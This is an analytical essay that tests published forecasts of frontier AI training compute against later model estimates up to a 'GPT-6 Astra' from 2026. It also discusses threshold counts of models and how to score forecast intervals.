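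Lyzhov's 2021 analysis seems to explain the forecast error much better. With a doubling time of two years, compute would have grown 2.4-fold by the time of GPT-3, only 0.2 orders of magnitude more than it actually did. But Lyzhov estimated a doubling time of more than two years partly by comparing GPT-3 with AlphaGo Zero, so the agreement is circular.

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, estimated that growth that fast could continue for at most 3.5 to 10 more years. That upper limit held, but it would have been far too long as a prediction, because the record for training compute barely rose until late 2021.

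### Extending a line from GPT-3

In 2024, Epoch AI tested its growth rates of 4x and 5x a year by starting from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP and predicting the compute of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. The compute of both models fell between the two predictions. The next table repeats the calculation and adds three later models that set records for training compute. Its predictions differ slightly from Epoch's rounded figures, and the compute of every model in it is a third-party estimate.

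| Model | Release | Estimated FLOP | At 4x a year | At 5x a year | Actual growth a year since GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.6x |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 4.0 × 10²⁵ | 8.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.3x |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 6.0 × 10²⁶ | 4.7x |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 3.6 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁷ | 4.3x |
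| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 1.9 × 10²⁷ | 7.6 × 10²⁷ | 3.6x |

The range stayed accurate for more than a year after Epoch published it. This is a better result than the original test because nobody could have fitted the rates to Grok 3 or Grok 4, which were released later. Astra is the first of these models to fall below the range. Its forecast is too high by a factor of two (0.30 OOM) assuming growth of 4x a year, and by a factor of eight (0.91 OOM) assuming 5x.

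Testing the forecast only on the release dates of record models makes it look more accurate than it is, because the compute record has just jumped. A month before Grok 3 came out, the same forecast was 4 to 11 times too high. Astra's shortfall is more notable because it occurred on one of these favourable dates.

The attribution procedure explains little of this miss. A growth rate of 4.5x a year, the middle of Epoch's range, gives a forecast of 3.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is 0.62 orders of magnitude (OOM) too high. Correcting GPT-3's figure from 3 × 10²³ to 3.1 × 10²³ changes almost nothing, and the forecast contains no value set by judgment. Epoch AI now gives 5x a year for frontier language models since 2020, which increases the miss to 0.91 OOM. If growth fell from 5x to 3.6x a year at the start of 2025, as it might if training runs stopped getting longer, the miss would shrink to 0.67 OOM,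 so most of it would remain. The 2025 date is only an illustration.

The 5x estimate may not include any models from Astra's generation. According to Epoch AI, the trend for the five largest models has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020. At 5x a year, that rise takes 5.7 years, which suggests the fitted data end around autumn 2025. If so, the estimate is not evidence against a slowdown in 2026.

### Why GPT-6 Astra fell below the line

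Growth may have slowed, as hardware limits alone don't explain the whole shortfall. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site in December 2025 could complete over 20 such runs a month in 16-bit arithmetic, or about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP a month. That site could have reached the 4x line's figure for Astra in four to five months. The 5x line's figure would have taken about 18 months, or nine with 8-bit arithmetic, which was probably too long for a model due in September 2026.

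Developers may also have had better uses for their chips. Josh You of Epoch told Transformer in 2025 that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 GPUs, at a time when OpenAI had around 500,000. Using about half of them for three months would, in You's words, be "pretty irresponsible", because the company also needed them for experiments and serving users. Astra's cluster was equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, so OpenAI seems to have reached that scale only once it had many more chips. If growth really slowed, most of the ten largest models of 2026 should also fall below the old trend, and the average for 2027 should stay below it.

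Ordinary scatter could explain the shortfall from the 4x-a-year line, but probably not the shortfall from the 5x line. Year-end records since 2020 have scattered around their own trend line by about 0.27 orders of magnitude (OOM). Scatter affects both GPT-3 and Astra, so the typical error in the growth between them is 0.27 × √2, or 0.38 OOM. The shortfall is 0.8 times this error for the 4x line and 2.4 times for the 5x line. The scatter estimate is rough because it is based on only seven values, including Astra.

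The next large runs will help distinguish scatter from slower growth. PC Gamer reports plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online. If OpenAI used all of them for one run with the same chips, format and duration as Astra's, it would use about 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A model trained with that much compute and released by March 2027 would be back on the 4x line, though the 5x line passed that level in April 2026.

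Astra's compute estimate could also be wrong, since it depends on the number of chips and on guesses about how OpenAI used them. If its 90% interval extends a factor of ten either way, the chance that Astra used at least as much compute as the 4x line predicted is about 31%, and the chance for the 5x line is about 7%. The 7% may be too high, because a cluster of 100,000 Blackwell GPUs running in 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation would need almost a year to perform the 7.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP that the 5x line predicted. OpenAI could remove most of this uncertainty by publishing the number format and the length of the run.

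Finally, someone may have trained a larger model without disclosing its compute. Epoch has no compute figure for about half of its notable models, including many of the newest leading ones, and companies also train models they don't release. Apart from errors in the estimates, the known record can't be higher than the true one, so undisclosed runs can explain why a forecast looks too high but not why one looks too low. Later disclosures, reports to regulators and the power use of large sites could reveal such a run. It would need about twice Astra's compute to put the true record back on the 4x line.

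These explanations can all be partly true. Scatter or a modest error in the estimate is enough to make growth of 4x a year since GPT-3 consistent with the evidence. Growth of 5x a year would require at least two of the explanations together, or a very large undisclosed training run.

### Counting models above a threshold

Two forecasts from spring 2025 predicted how many models would pass a given amount of compute. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected the total supply of AI compute and then divided it among models:

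1. Total compute for AI grows about 4.1x a year. This is a weighted average of 3.4x, from a 2024 analysis by Dean, and 6.3x, the growth in total training compute from 2017 to 2023. Dean's figure gets three times the weight.
2. Training of released models takes 40% of the total in 2025 and 2026, then 30%.
3. The largest model takes between 5% and 50% of each year's training compute.
4. The rest of the training compute goes to models of different sizes in roughly the historical pattern. Models ten times larger receive about 8 to 12.6 times as much compute as a group.
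5. The simulation draws models in each size range until it has used up that range's compute, then counts those above the threshold.

Kumar and Manning ran this 1,000 times and published the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. They say that the weights in the first step are their own judgement. The share taken by the largest model strongly affects the count, because a small share leaves room for many developers near the frontier. At most two models a year can be that large if the share is 50%, and up to twenty can if it is 5%.

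Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts from the largest run instead. It estimates that run's compute by multiplying investment in the training cluster by computing speed per dollar and by training time, then uses the historical distribution to place other models below the record. In the median scenario, the largest run grows 4.6x a year and the number of notable models grows 18% a year. This forecast also involved judgement, as Epoch cut the median investment for 2030 from about $300 billion to $200 billion after finding that the first version implied an unreasonable demand for power.

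In the next table, brackets hold Kumar and Manning's 90% intervals. Epoch's dates refer to the start of the following year.

| End of | Above 10²⁵, Kumar and Manning | Above 10²⁶, Kumar and Manning | Above 10²⁷, Kumar and Manning | Above 10²⁶, Epoch AI median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) | 0 (0 to 0) | 10 |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) | 2 (0 to 5) | 30 |
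| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) | 10 (1 to 20) | 80 |

For the start of 2027, Epoch's conservative scenario gives about 10 models above 10²⁶ and its aggressive one about 80.

Kumar and Manning's median forecasts for the number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP are 23 at the end of 2024 and 45 at the end of 2025. Growth at a constant rate between them would give 32 in mid-2025, close to the 33 models Epoch AI had identified by then. But Epoch also listed 22 models that might be over the threshold, so the true number could have been as high as 55.

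The comparison for the end of 2026 is less clear. Our World in Data shows no models above 10²⁷ FLOP, which is within Kumar and Manning's interval of 0 to 5 but below their median of 2. However, the highest estimate in the database, Astra's, is only 6% below that threshold. If that estimate has a 90% interval of a factor of ten either way, there is about a 48% chance that Astra's training compute was above 10²⁷ FLOP.

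Epoch's named list stops in mid-2025, but at least eight models are above 10²⁶ if the estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 still stands. The seven models with the highest estimates all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google, so their estimates must be at least as high as Claude Opus 4's.

If half of the models above the threshold have no recorded compute figure, the eight recorded models imply a total of about sixteen. That falls between Epoch's conservative and median scenarios and inside Kumar and Manning's interval, though two-thirds of the models would have to lack a figure for the total to match their median of 24. Because eight is only a minimum, neither forecast has clearly failed. But Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which rules out some likely candidates for the uncounted models.

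A count that includes the missing models may also be the wrong one to compare with these forecasts, because Epoch AI defined its projection as a count of notable models whose compute it could estimate, and Kumar and Manning fitted theirs to models with recorded compute. If developers disclose less each year, both forecasts can be higher than the database count even if they match the actual number of models. A forecaster needs to decide in advance which of these two counts to judge the forecast against.

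The count also depends on how a model is defined. Epoch counts distinct training runs, so it treats DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model, since R1 is a further-trained version of V3. A regulator that counted each version separately would get a higher number from the same releases. It is also too early for a final count, because models enter the database months after release.

### Testing a method on the data that shaped it

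Epoch's original GPT-3 test was not a real forecast, because its growth rates came from data up to May 2024, which included GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Those two models had little direct effect on the growth rates. In a top-ten fit of about 95 models over fourteen years, a single model at the end of the period that is 0.73 OOM off the trend changes the slope by only about 0.003 OOM a year. The larger problem is that Epoch chose to summarise several estimates as "4–5x" after seeing how much compute recent models had used.

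Epoch AI also ran a stricter version using growth rates from before GPT-3, which were 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x a year for the frontier. The next table projects both rates forward from GPT-3.

| Model | At 3.2x a year | At 6.9x a year | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7.7 × 10²⁴ | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 9 |
| Gemini Ultra | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 5.8 × 10²⁸ | 130 |

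All three models fall inside these ranges, but the range for Astra covers more than two orders of magnitude, so it was unlikely to exclude the actual value. A forecaster using only the frontier rate, the more natural choice for predicting a record, would have overestimated training compute by a factor of three for GPT-4 and more than sixty for Astra.

Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and all 24 counts they compared fell inside their 90% intervals. They call this considerable evidence that their future intervals will hold. That seems too strong, because they fitted the method to data from 2017 to 2023, so the test years helped set the ranges for its inputs.

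Epoch AI tested its method by using older data to predict how many new models would exceed each of four training compute thresholds in 2024. With data only up to 2022, the predictions were off by an average of 5 models. With data up to 2019, the average error was 8.5. The test was still easier than forecasting at the time. It extended the trend in training compute directly, without the investment model used in the published projection. If Epoch used its present database, the test also included older models that became notable only later, for example by collecting enough citations.

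The recorded outcomes can change with the version of the database. Kumar and Manning recorded two models above 10²³ FLOP at the end of 2020 and nine at the end of 2021, while another version of Epoch's table lists three and eleven. Both sets of counts fall within Kumar and Manning's intervals, but the counts are so small that one or two models added to the database later could put a count outside its interval.

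### Coverage and scoring

The simplest test of published intervals is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside them. All 24 outcomes fell inside Kumar and Manning's intervals, which is slightly too good and is weak evidence that the intervals are too wide. If the outcomes were independent and each had a 90% chance of falling inside, all 24 would fall inside only 8% of the time. Four of the 24 hardly test the intervals, because both the interval and the outcome were zero. For the remaining 20, the chance is 12%.

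The outcomes are not independent either. Twelve of the counts, three for each year from 2020 to 2023, cover models within 0.5, 1 or 1.5 OOM of the largest run. All three counts for 2020 were below the forecast median, but none of the nine for later years was. If each year counts as one outcome, there are only four. That is too few to distinguish well between correct 90% intervals, which would contain all four outcomes 66% of the time, and intervals that cover only 70% of outcomes, which would still contain all four 24% of the time.

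Coverage also has a loophole. A forecaster could get exactly 90% by giving an absurdly wide interval nine times out of ten and an absurd one the tenth time. A proper scoring rule closes it, because forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. For an interval from L to U, one such rule is the interval score, where lower is better:

score = (U − L) + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome falls outside

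For a 90% interval α is 0.1, so each unit outside costs 20. The first term penalises width and the second penalises overconfidence.

Kumar and Manning's interval for the number of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at the end of 2026 is 12 to 38. This example compares it with an invented interval of 5 to 80, scoring both on base-10 logs of the counts.

| Final count | Kumar and Manning, 12 to 38 | Rival, 5 to 80 |
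|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.50 + 20 × 0.18 = 4.0 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 1.2 |

The rival forecast scores better if the final count is eight, the known minimum, and worse if it is sixteen. The ranking depends on how the scorer treats models with no compute figure. Epoch's range of 10 to 80 can't be scored this way because Epoch gave no probabilities for its conservative and aggressive scenarios. Its published 80% intervals don't solve the problem because they leave out uncertainty about investment and the number of models.

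A few outcomes can show that a forecast was very bad, but they can't rank good forecasts. A forecaster would need roughly 70 independent outcomes to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, that supposed 90% intervals cover only 80%. Only a handful of training runs have set compute records since GPT-3. Counting models at many compute thresholds gives more numbers to score, but a single change in how fast the largest runs grow moves most of them together.
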